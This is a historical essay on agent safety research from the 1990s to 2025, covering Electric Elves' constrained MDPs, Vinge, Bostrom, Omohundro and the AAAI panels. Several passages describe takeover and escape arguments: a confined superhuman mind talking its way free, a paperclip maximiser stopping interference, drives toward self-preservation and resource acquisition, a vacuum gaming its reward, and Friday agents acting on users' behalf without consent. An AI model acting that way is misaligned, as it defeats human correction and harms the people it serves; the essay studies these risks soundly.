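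Remote Agent is good evidence that model checking can find serious errors in a working autonomous system that testing would miss. It is much weaker evidence for Gordon's approach, because the engineers checked fixed software for timing and coordination faults, whereas she proposed to recheck an agent's plan each time learning changed it. The five errors also concerned whether the software would keep running properly, not whether the plans it carried out would do any harm.

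## A reply from agents in daily use, 2001 and 2002

In August 2001, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* at a workshop in Seattle. They subtitled it a response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Pynadath and Tambe's agents were already rescheduling real people's meetings, whereas Weld and Etzioni had no results from a working softbot and Gordon had tested her methods on imaginary rovers and random plans.

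Pynadath and Tambe let users forbid or require certain behaviour, and used an algorithm that respected these rules even though the outcomes of the agent's actions were uncertain. Their longer article with Paul Scerri, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), describes the agents, the mathematics and several months of use.

### Electric Elves

The agents belonged to a project called Electric Elves at the university's Information Sciences Institute. Each user in the research group had a personal agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule a meeting when its user was running late, volunteer the user for a presentation, order lunch, and post the user's location on a web page. It reached people through their workstations, mobile phones and Palm handheld computers. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December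 2000. The agents ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings.

Whenever the first version of Friday had to make a decision, it recorded a dozen facts about the situation and asked its user which action they preferred and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program used the answers to build two decision trees (branching series of questions), one to choose an action and the other to decide whether to ask the user first.

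When Friday had learned to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely, while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. Scerri and colleagues report four "dramatic failures" that followed:

- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
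- One Friday delayed a meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

These harms were small, but they fell partly on people who had given the agent no instructions. The fifty delays also show how a harmless action can become a nuisance when repeated. Friday was applying its learned rule correctly, and a constraint against delays of more than five minutes would have allowed all fifty.

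### When an action has several possible results

The 1994 definition of `dont-disturb` checks the description of the world after each action in a plan, and so assumes there is only one. But when Friday asks its user a question, the user may answer at once, much later or never. The average reply took five minutes if the user was at a workstation and an hour if Friday wrote to a Palm. Replies to questions about giving a presentation took about two days.

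The same difficulty affects `paper.tex`. If archiving a file fails one time in a hundred, the plan "archive the paper, then delete it" has a one per cent chance of destroying the only copy. Archiving twice reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The agent needs conditional instructions to delete the paper if the copy is on tape and otherwise try again.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model that can represent such problems. It lists the states the agent might be in and the actions it can take in each. For each action, it gives the probability of every possible next state and a reward, which is negative for undesirable results. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy specifies one action for every state, so it covers unlucky outcomes as well as expected ones.

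Friday's model of a single meeting had about 2,800 states, each defined by facts such as the user's location, the time left before the meeting, and whether the user had replied. Friday could find the policy with the highest expected reward by value iteration, a standard method that starts with the immediate reward in each state and repeatedly updates that value to account for rewards that may follow.

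### Forbidden and required

Users may know exactly what they want from an agent but not how to express it as rewards and probabilities. Scerri and colleagues therefore gave users a simple tool for entering constraints. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask before acting in certain situations.

There are four kinds of constraint. Let π be the policy and *s* the state in which the agent starts.

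| Constraint | What the policy must ensure |
|---|---|
| Forbidden state *f* | Pr(the agent ever reaches *f*, given *s* and π) = 0 |
| Forbidden action *a* in state *f* | Pr(the agent ever reaches *f* and then takes *a*, given *s* and π) = 0 |
| Required state *r* | Pr(the agent eventually reaches *r*, given *s* and π) = 1 |
| Required action *a* in state *r* | Pr(the agent eventually reaches *r* and then takes *a*, given *s* and π) = 1 |

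A probability of zero is a demanding standard, because one possible unlucky outcome rules out an action taken much earlier. The following example simplifies the lunchtime constraint and uses invented numbers.

A meeting is due to start at 11:00, and Friday's user is missing. Friday can delay the meeting by half an hour or move it to 2:00. If it chooses the half-hour delay, the user has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 11:30. If she doesn't, the only free slot left is noon, which she has forbidden.

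| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00, user missing | Delay half an hour | Meeting starts at 11:30 (90%); 11:30, user still missing (10%) |
| 11:00, user missing | Move to 2:00 | Meeting at 2:00 (100%) |
| 11:30, user still missing | Move to noon | Meeting at noon (100%) |

The constraint mentions only the noon meeting, but it also rules out earlier actions. Friday may not move the meeting to noon, because that leads to the forbidden state. Moving it to noon is the only action available at 11:30 if the user is missing, so Friday must also avoid reaching 11:30 with the user missing. A half-hour delay has a 10 per cent chance of leading there, so Friday must move the meeting to 2:00 instead.

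Suppose the short delay causes the group 5 points of inconvenience, moving the meeting to 2:00 causes 20, and a noon meeting causes 50. With a 0.1 chance of ending up at noon, the short delay's expected inconvenience is 5 + (0.1 × 50) = 10, so an agent that considered only inconvenience would choose it. The constraint makes Friday move the meeting to 2:00 instead, and would do so even if the chance of ending up at noon were one in a million.

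### What the algorithm guarantees

Ordinary value iteration gives each state one number, the expected reward from then on. Scerri and colleagues replace it with three entries, ⟨*F*, *N*, *U*⟩. *F* is true if the agent might break a forbidding constraint from this state, *N* is the set of requirements the agent is certain to meet, and *U* is the expected reward. When the algorithm compares two actions, it first chooses one for which *F* is false. If that doesn't decide between them, it chooses one that meets additional requirements, and only then the one with the higher reward. The 1994 proposal also used a fixed ranking.

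They prove that an agent following the resulting policy has zero probability of breaking a forbidding constraint exactly when *F* is false for its starting state. They sketch a similar proof for the requirements. The constraints add little computation because the extra work grows only in proportion to their number.

The algorithm is stricter about requirements than the definition suggests. If the softbot must get `paper.tex` onto tape and keeps trying after each failure, it will eventually succeed with probability 1, but no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough. Scerri and colleagues chose to count such cases as failing the requirement.

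An idle agent always satisfies `dont-disturb`, but it may break one of these constraints. If a colleague has already booked the meeting for noon, Friday starts in a forbidden state and is in violation whatever it does. Scerri and colleagues point out that the agent can detect such problems from *F* and *N* and notify the user.

If no safe action exists, however, *F* does not distinguish a small risk from a large one. It is true both for an action with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the constraint and for one with a 50% chance. The algorithm then compares the actions by requirements and reward, and may choose the more dangerous one unless the designer has also given the harm a large penalty.

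The guarantee also depends on the model's probabilities. In Friday's model, users who replied were always right. Suppose the user in the example had replied that she would arrive by 11:30. The model would then treat the half-hour delay as perfectly safe. If she got stuck in traffic, Friday would have only the noon slot left at 11:30, a state its model had given zero probability.

### Deciding when to ask

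Friday's other safeguard was adjustable autonomy, in which the agent decides when to act alone and when to pass a decision to a person. Maes and Kozierok's agents already did something similar with their confidence thresholds. Asking does little harm when it only interrupts the user, but if several people are waiting for an answer, the delay can harm them far more than it harms the user. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* faults existing research for overlooking this problem and mostly considering one agent and one person.

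The first version of Friday made mistakes because it chose only once between asking and acting, or switched after a fixed time. Scerri and colleagues proposed that the agent plan a sequence of steps. It might ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time if no answer came, ask again, and finally decide for itself. The best sequence depends on how likely the user is to reply, how much better the user's decision would be than the agent's, how quickly the harm from waiting grows, and how much a postponement would annoy everyone.

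They calculated the expected value of several sequences for different kinds of meeting. The table gives two of the cases.

| Sequence | Small meeting, active participant, in the office | Large meeting, passive participant, away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | About −200,000 trillion |
| Ask, then decide if no answer comes | 41.9 | 14.6 |
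| Ask, postpone the meeting, then decide | 42.05 | 7.7 |

The very large negative number comes from an assumption that the cost of waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking of the options is more informative than their values. Waiting indefinitely is by far the worst choice in both cases. Asking the user first helps a lot if she is in her office, but doesn't help if she is away and unlikely to answer in time.

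Users could combine the two safeguards by forbidding Friday, in a particular state, to do anything except ask. A user who always answers messages when she is in the office might reasonably set this rule for that state. But if she ignored the message, Friday could not take the decision back while she stayed there, and her colleagues would be left waiting as before. The algorithm applied constraints before it considered costs, so the cost of their wait could not change the outcome. A constraint may therefore protect the user while harming others, and the system had no separate constraint to protect the people in the meeting room.

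### What the evaluation measured

The researchers replaced the decision trees with MDPs, and Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four serious mistakes happened again. Friday's remaining errors were usually minor, such as asking its user a few minutes earlier than necessary. For most users, about half of the monitored meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. The agents also chose the speaker for five of the group's seven research presentations. Group members now sent very few e-mails about late meetings.

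This help also had drawbacks. Some people felt they had less privacy because the web page constantly showed where they were, and using credit card numbers to order lunch raised a security problem. Some users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. None of the constraints in this report's earlier examples would detect this side effect, since the agent changed people's habits without taking any forbidden action.

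The results are encouraging, but the users belonged to the research group that built the system and included all three of the article's authors. No comparison group used the old version at the same time.

Scerri and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the costs in the MDP, not to the users' constraints. Friday stopped cancelling important meetings because a wrong cancellation now had a large cost. It preferred one long delay to many short ones because the short ones had a higher total cost. The designers also gave a fourth delay of the same meeting an infinite cost, which in effect forbade it. The deployment is thus better evidence for weighing costs, which Weld and Etzioni had rejected as too slow, than for the harm constraints they proposed in 1994. Weighing costs was fast enough here because each meeting had only a few thousand states.

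A separate experiment measured how the constraints affected planning. The researchers collected the ten different constraints that users had written and added them to the model one at a time. Together, the constraints ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 states and reduced the average number of actions available in each remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies fell to roughly the square root of the original number. Finding the best policy took 28 per cent less time, and 53 per cent less in the largest of three expanded versions of the model.

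Weld and Etzioni had feared that constraints might make a planner search for much longer. In this case the constraints shortened the search, because value iteration examines every permitted state and the constraints left fewer of them. The experiment did not measure how often a constraint prevented harm.

It did give some indication of how many rules people will write. No user was able or willing to supply ten, even in an office where they knew the designers personally. This is a serious problem for any approach that expects users to list what an agent must protect. Friday could still behave sensibly because its designers had built most of the costs into the model.

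### The Safe Learning Agents symposium

In March 2002 AAAI held a spring symposium on Safe Learning Agents in Palo Alto. The contents page of its proceedings, *Safe Learning Agents*, lists only ten papers, including one on adjustable autonomy by the Electric Elves group. The page omits an introductory paper by Mike Barley and Hans Guesgen that later writers cite. Chien also gave an invited talk on spacecraft, *Learning Space Exploration Agents* (2002).

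Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the journal version of their work, *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), the program learns only how to switch between controllers that an engineer has designed in advance. The design uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves somewhat like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If every controller makes this quantity fall, the system will settle down no matter how the program switches between them, so this kind of learning, like Gordon's deletions, needs no check afterward.

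Other participants disagreed about whether reinforcement learning belonged in a safe agent. One contribution argued that its behaviour was too hard to predict and that designers should use logic-based learning instead. David Musliner complained that most research ignored time, both in the learning and in the behaviour an agent learned, even though a safe response is of little use if the agent finds it too late.

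A team at Motorola wanted to build software that would warn distracted drivers and adapt to each one. In *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, Miller, Massey and Gardner proposed to prove that the adapted program met its constraints wherever they could, and to monitor any constraint they couldn't prove. They would also run the old version alongside the new one until they had enough experience to trust the new one. They had not yet worked out how much experience would be enough, or how to tell which constraints affected safety.

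In *What Monkeys See and Don't Do* (2002), Bryson and Hauser thought that safety and adaptability usually conflicted, because behaviour that can change is less reliable. Monkeys sometimes persist with a familiar method that keeps failing, even when they have a skill that would work. Bryson and Hauser suggested that such restrictions on learning might help keep an animal safe, and proposed to model them in software. Their paper summarised a grant application, and they told the organisers that they would probably withdraw the paper if they didn't get the grant.

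The field was small and young, and its members did not share a definition of safety. Perkins and Barto used the word to mean keeping a physical system stable, while Motorola used it to mean not distracting a driver. Another contribution examined whether learning would make a planning program worse at solving problems. One of the ten titles contains the phrase "value alignment", which later became common in writing about advanced AI, but most of the symposium dealt with particular machines and learning methods.

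The researchers knew one another's work. Pynadath and Tambe cited Weld and Etzioni's 1994 proposal and Gordon's work, and Gordon soon cited their reply and several of the symposium papers. But the connection to the 1994 proposal was already weakening. The longer article on Electric Elves, which appeared only a year after the reply, presents the same four kinds of constraint but cites neither the proposal nor Gordon's work.

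Some of the group continued to meet at workshops on safety and security in systems of many agents, which ran from 2004 to 2006. Selected results appeared in 2009 as *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*, whose six editors included Barley, Scerri and Gordon. One part of the book deals with preventing harm and responding to it. But the editors define a system's safety as its ability to deal with threats to its own goals, other than deliberate attacks by other agents or systems. Weld and Etzioni had been concerned instead with the threat that an agent's pursuit of its goals poses to everyone else.

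Similar methods reappeared much later under another name. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses value iteration to build a "shield", which restricts a learning agent's actions so it can explore safely. It cites papers from 2018 onward for the general idea of a shield.

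## Existential-risk writing from 1993, and how AI researchers received it by 2009

While Weld and Etzioni were working out how a softbot could avoid damaging a user's files, a few other writers were asking what would happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. They relied on an argument from the 1960s and wrote about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. By 2008 their ideas had attracted enough public attention that AAAI, the society that had hosted the 1994 talk and the 2002 symposium, asked a panel of leading researchers to assess them.

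### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

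Good's argument makes a better successor plausible, because the machine is a better designer than the people who built it. But it doesn't show that later improvements would come quickly, since his definition doesn't determine whether design times would shrink or grow. Suppose the first successor takes two years to design. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, they will all arrive within four years, however many there are. If each takes one and a half times as long, perhaps because the easy improvements come first, the tenth alone will take about 77 years.

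Good expected that designers would need to better understand the brain, human thought, or both. He described memory and meaning with a modified version of Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, which are groups of nerve cells that become active together. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the century. His argument depended on the machine being docile, but he gave no method for ensuring that it would be.

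### Vinge's case against confinement and rules

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point.

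Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely connected to their computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which all but the biological route depended on.

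Vinge also considered why the singularity might never happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single nerve cells did far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. This outcome resembles the case in which each successor takes longer to design than the last.

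If the Singularity was possible, though, Vinge thought nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against further progress would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first.

Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge rejected both proposals. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner in a house, held by masters who thought a million times more slowly than the prisoner. While a master spent one minute on a decision, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that also led to the prisoner's freedom.

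This example concerns only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like a person's that runs much faster. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. A dog's mind might run for the equivalent of a thousand years without producing any human insight, and people might be just as limited compared with a strongly superhuman mind.

Vinge objected to Asimov's laws on economic grounds. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than a machine without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous model. This objection would apply even if the laws worked perfectly, whereas Clarke, writing in the same year, doubted that such laws could control a machine at all.

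The 1994 constraints do reduce performance in this way. Weld and Etzioni's softbot sometimes refuses to make room on a full disk, while a softbot without constraints does so immediately. Weld and Etzioni expected society to reject the unconstrained agent, whereas Vinge would have expected it to win customers. Both predictions are plausible for softbots, because people who lose a thesis to one can switch to a safer product and warn their colleagues. Vinge, however, was writing about damage that might leave nobody able to learn from it. He probably overstated how regularly rules reduce performance, since users' constraints made planning faster in the Electric Elves experiment.

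He considered human extinction possible but thought other outcomes might be more frightening. Superhuman beings might treat people in as many different ways as people treat animals. He imagined minds equivalent to human ones working as components of larger systems, some of them only processing signals. He also mentioned Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", under which people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them, but admitted it was hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

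Vinge recommended intelligence amplification, which means using computers to extend human abilities. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, software that helps groups work together, and decision aids that take guidance from users as well as giving them information. He thought this would be easier than building a mind from nothing, and that the Internet was progressing fastest of all. These projects resemble the work of Maes and other interface researchers at the time. Vinge did not expect them to prevent the Singularity, but he hoped they would lead to a better version of it. He conceded that people might not know which actions would help, and compared the problem to choosing the right push to start an avalanche.

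Even sympathetic readers found this speculative. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of thought about AI and human extinction, Burden (2023) recounts that the futurist Ray Kurzweil adopted a much more optimistic version of the idea and dated the Singularity to 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees, who took many threats to humanity seriously, placed both Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Burden considers Rees's scepticism reasonable because the arguments so far had no formal framework or observations to support them.

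### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI safely, and set out his approach the following year in *Creating Friendly AI*. He envisioned a system that could rewrite itself and would quickly become superintelligent. In his default scenario, the first such machine would have at least the potential for "nearly absolute physical power" over the world. He thought this was unavoidable because of how fast a machine could improve itself, but that people could influence how the machine would use its power.

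Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the machine Friendly, which Burden summarizes as generally benevolent, with actions that on the whole benefit humanity. Its main goal would be to become more Friendly. It would start with some idea of what that meant and revise it through experience, using Bayesian methods, which adjust degrees of belief as evidence comes in.

Unlike an Asimov-style law or a `dont-disturb` constraint, such a goal can correct itself. The backup constraint, for example, protects the existence of `paper.tex` but not its contents. A softbot that had emptied the file would keep the faulty constraint until a person rewrote it. Yudkowsky's kind of machine could treat the user's dismay as evidence that it had misunderstood what to protect.

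But a goal that changes is harder to check. Gordon could reverify a rover's plan after it changed because the property being checked stayed the same. If the machine also learns what counts as acceptable, a check against its old standard may reject a valid correction, and a check against the new one may approve a mistake it has just learned. Self-modification makes the problem worse because the machine could also rewrite the part that does the checking.

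Yudkowsky later proposed a standard for the machine's values, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, where those wants agreed. Burden notes that the proposal doesn't specify how much agreement is enough, and that Yudkowsky meant it as a philosophy of design rather than a blueprint. Clarke had expected a political process to produce generalities that no programmer could implement, and a programmer would face much the same difficulty with this proposal.

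Yudkowsky came to regard most of his pre-2002 work as obsolete. The institute gradually stopped trying to create advanced AI and concentrated on its dangers. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which Muehlhauser interviewed Gordon.

### Paperclips and drives

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included badly designed superintelligence among many possible causes of extinction. In 2003 he gave the best-known example of how this might happen, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to manufacture paperclips. Burden explains that the machine would do best by converting the Earth, including everyone on it, into a paperclip factory. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips.

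The paperclip machine is a much larger version of the softbot that satisfies a request to find a core dump by renaming `paper.tex`. The softbot accepts the first plan that works and stops once a file has the right name, whereas the paperclip machine can always do better by making more paperclips.

Bostrom later considered whether it would help to limit the machine's goal, such as to making one million paperclips and then shutting down. If the machine acts to maximize its certainty that it has made them all, it can always count again, in case it miscounted or its hardware failed. It could end up turning the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

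A classical planner would not do this, because it assumes that its actions have predictable effects and would stop after planning the millionth paperclip. The problem arises when a designer drops that assumption and programs the machine to maximise the probability of success. The designers of Friday, the Electric Elves agent, had stopped its long series of small delays by penalising them heavily. The same repair would work for paperclips if the designer thought of it in time, or if the machine allowed a correction afterward.

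Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that many kinds of goal-seeking machine would resist correction, whatever their goals. He claimed that they would tend to protect and improve themselves, behave rationally, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources, even if nobody designed them to. A machine that no longer exists can't achieve its goal, and one whose goal has changed is unlikely to achieve the old one.

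Part of this reasoning already applies to a softbot's planner. Suppose a softbot has to free some memory by stopping other programs and then e-mail a report. If the planner's description of every action includes the precondition that the softbot is running, the planner will detect that stopping the softbot's own program threatens the e-mail step. It will therefore protect that program, though it would still delete `paper.tex`, because the plan doesn't depend on that file. The designers of the UNIX Consultant had deliberately ranked "staying alive" highest, whereas this planner arrives at something similar through ordinary threat detection.

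The resemblance is limited, because the softbot has no reason to keep running once it has sent the e-mail. It also assumes that nobody else changes the world, so it would not foresee a person trying to shut it down. Omohundro's argument becomes worrying for a machine that has long-term goals and a model of the world that includes people who might interfere.

Bostrom's examination of superintelligence assumed a machine that always chose whatever had the highest expected value. Burden questions whether advanced machines would pursue goals this consistently. People are the most generally intelligent beings known, yet they often act from anger or sadness and make poor decisions, so human-level intelligence doesn't require consistently maximising expected value. It is unclear whether greater intelligence would.

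According to Burden, the writers of this period mostly showed how hard it would be to specify a superintelligent machine's goals or predict its behaviour. Many of the problems looked intractable, partly because the writers had defined the machine as able to outwit people every time. Weld and Etzioni's problem was tractable because a person would describe every action the softbot could take.

### The AAAI panel

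In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel to study the long-term effects of AI on society. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's published terms of reference cite Good and Vinge for the idea that powerful machines might bring unstoppable change, and Asimov's laws for the need for rules of behaviour in autonomous systems. The panel was to sort the "myths and potential realities" in public anxieties about AI, and to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain what autonomous systems do.

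The panel's 25 members included Oren Etzioni, Diana Spears (formerly Gordon) and Milind Tambe, who had all worked on constraining or checking agents. The panel assessed the ideas of Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, none of whom was a member.

The panel divided into three groups. David McAllester chaired one on the pace of AI research, public concerns about it, and control. David Waltz chaired another on ethical and legal questions. Tambe's group was titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", although the chairs' report describes the remaining group as addressing shorter-term challenges.

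After several months of discussion by e-mail and telephone, members met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's caption to the group photograph lists nineteen people, including Spears and Tambe but not Etzioni, who may have attended but missed the photograph.

The organisers chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility but faced a very different situation. The biologists had only recently learned to modify genes and had met during a moratorium on some of their research, whereas AI had progressed gradually and its researchers said openly that the pace was somewhat disappointing.

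### What the chairs reported

In their interim report, published in August 2009, Horvitz and Selman described the panel as sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They thought futurists and novelists focused on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

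These are the chairs' summaries of a long discussion. They attribute opinions only to "panelists" or "some panelists" and report no vote, so readers can't tell what Etzioni, Spears or Tambe thought about an intelligence explosion, or whether any member dissented.

The interim report also gives little of the reasoning behind the scepticism. Its remark about slow progress is the closest it comes to a reason. Slow progress counts against an explosion happening soon, but it counts less against Good's argument, which concerns what happens after somebody builds the first ultraintelligent machine, however long that takes. Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to study how likely the various kinds were. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that scientists should already be reassuring the public, unless the panel thought the probability was low but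 worth estimating more carefully.

The panel looked at existing efforts to guide the behaviour of autonomous systems, some of which Horvitz and Selman compared to a formal study of Asimov's laws. They cite no papers, but their description closely fits the work of Etzioni, Spears and Tambe. Despite the scepticism, the members all wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. An engineer could want this for a spacecraft or a disk-cleaning program without accepting Vinge's claims.

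The group on shorter-term challenges recommended research on privacy, on programs that explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments might one day produce malware that learned about its victims over a long period and then secretly acted against them. The chairs knew of no such case so far, and recommended working on defences before one occurred.

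The ethical and legal group considered programs that might choose medical treatments or weapons targets, and asked who would be liable if one behaved in a costly and unforeseen way. Sixteen years earlier, Clarke had wanted legislators to settle the same question. The group also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings, which resembles Norman's concern about agents with human faces.

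The outreach did not begin well. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists some of the July 2009 coverage, starting with a New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

No final report had appeared by 2012. That year, a book on the Singularity reprinted the interim report as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), followed by two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the panel's caution reflected disappointment that no breakthrough had come. He believed brain research might still produce one, and cited "deep machine learning" as a promising field that had grown out of such research. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and then ask how much time people would have before they lost control of it. He warned that simply dismissing the possibility might prove to be "a historical mistake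 of epic proportions".

Vinge's reply was far milder. He listed the points he agreed with, especially the need for better tools for collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important measure for securing a good outcome. Although he had written the panel's most alarming source, he and the panel recommended much the same work on this point. He added that discussion of the Singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster, and that more and more people would join in, mostly for happy reasons.

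### The 2025 report

AAAI returned to these questions in a much longer study of AI research. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, led the study with 24 other researchers, seven of whom had served on the earlier panel, including both of its chairs, Etzioni and Tambe. Rodney Brooks, whose case for physical robots Etzioni had disputed in 1993, also took part, but Spears did not.

The authors of the chapter on ethics and safety, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, take the loss of control much more seriously than the 2009 summary does. In the report, AAAI (2025), they quote Alan Turing's remark of 1951 that people should expect machines to take control, and call this the obvious consequence of making machines more capable than humans. They then set out the argument in more detail:

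- People find it hard to specify objectives correctly. The chapter calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.
- A highly capable machine is therefore very likely to pursue objectives that conflict with human ones.
- Self-preservation and acquiring resources help with almost any objective, which makes such a machine harder to stop.

The last point is Omohundro's, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have been familiar with all three points. In 2009 the chairs had associated loss of control mainly with novels, films and futurists. Conitzer and Russell present it as a concern that many leading academic researchers now share, some of whom had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development.

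Part of the reason is that some of the old speculation had become practical. Conitzer and Russell observe that, five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system by asking it, in plain English, to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. Developers now did this, but Conitzer and Russell call such methods extremely brittle and doubt that any of them is the right approach. They also reject a strict division between present and future harms, because machines can already be unsafe and because building one with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical.

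The 2009 panel imagined criminal uses of AI before it knew of any. The later chapter describes a real case of romance scammers using AI to change their faces during live video calls.

The chapter was written by two people, one of them among the best-known advocates of its central argument, so it can't represent the whole profession. The study also included a survey that 475 people answered, about two-thirds of them from universities. Of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 67.5 per cent considered the subject relevant or very relevant to their own research. Their most common concerns were misinformation (75 per cent) and privacy (just under 59 per cent). About 56 per cent thought that researchers concerned with short-term and long-term problems should coordinate more effectively.

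Respondents were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Seventy per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. Teun van der Weij reports in a post on the forum LessWrong that 77 per cent prioritised systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 per cent preferred to pursue AGI directly.

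The 76 per cent doubted that enlarging current systems would lead to AGI, but a researcher could hold that view and still expect AGI to arrive by another route, or fear losing control of it when it did. The figure therefore doesn't show that the scepticism of 2009 continued. The answers also date from late 2024 or early 2025, and opinions in the field can change quickly. There is no earlier survey to compare them with, because the 2009 report contains only the chairs' impressions of 25 people.

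The clearest continuity between the two reports is their interest in verification. The 2025 chapter on reasoning describes guarantees of correctness as particularly important for agents that operate autonomously. But in the survey, only 37.4 per cent of those who answered said a process needs guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning. Conitzer and Russell ask whether anyone can formally verify that a system meets safety requirements, or whether this is "hopeless in the age of neural networks".

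Alan Mackworth, who served on both panels, led the chapter on machines with physical bodies. One of its open questions is how formal methods could prove that such a machine almost always achieves its goals without violating safety constraints. Gordon had verified two properties for her imaginary rovers and lander, whose combined plan had at most twelve states.

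## How AI safety research returned to the 1994 questions, 2015 to 2026

Six years after the Asilomar meeting, another conference led to a much longer list of safety problems for AI researchers. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) drew up the list in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with help from attendees. It first appeared in AI Magazine in 2015, and an open letter based on it collected more than 8,000 signatures.

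Russell and colleagues quote Weld and Etzioni's warning that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless somebody finds a credible way to make them safe. They then divide the work of making AI systems robust into four parts:

- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity: making sure that a system with those properties doesn't also do something unwanted.
- Security: preventing unauthorised people from manipulating it.
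- Control: enabling people to correct it once it is running.

A proof about an agent combines assumptions about its environment with requirements for its behaviour, and the agent can do harm if either is wrong. The backup constraint from 1994 can fail in both ways. A colleague may edit `paper.tex` after the softbot has archived it, or the softbot may empty the file instead of deleting it. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a requirement correct, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

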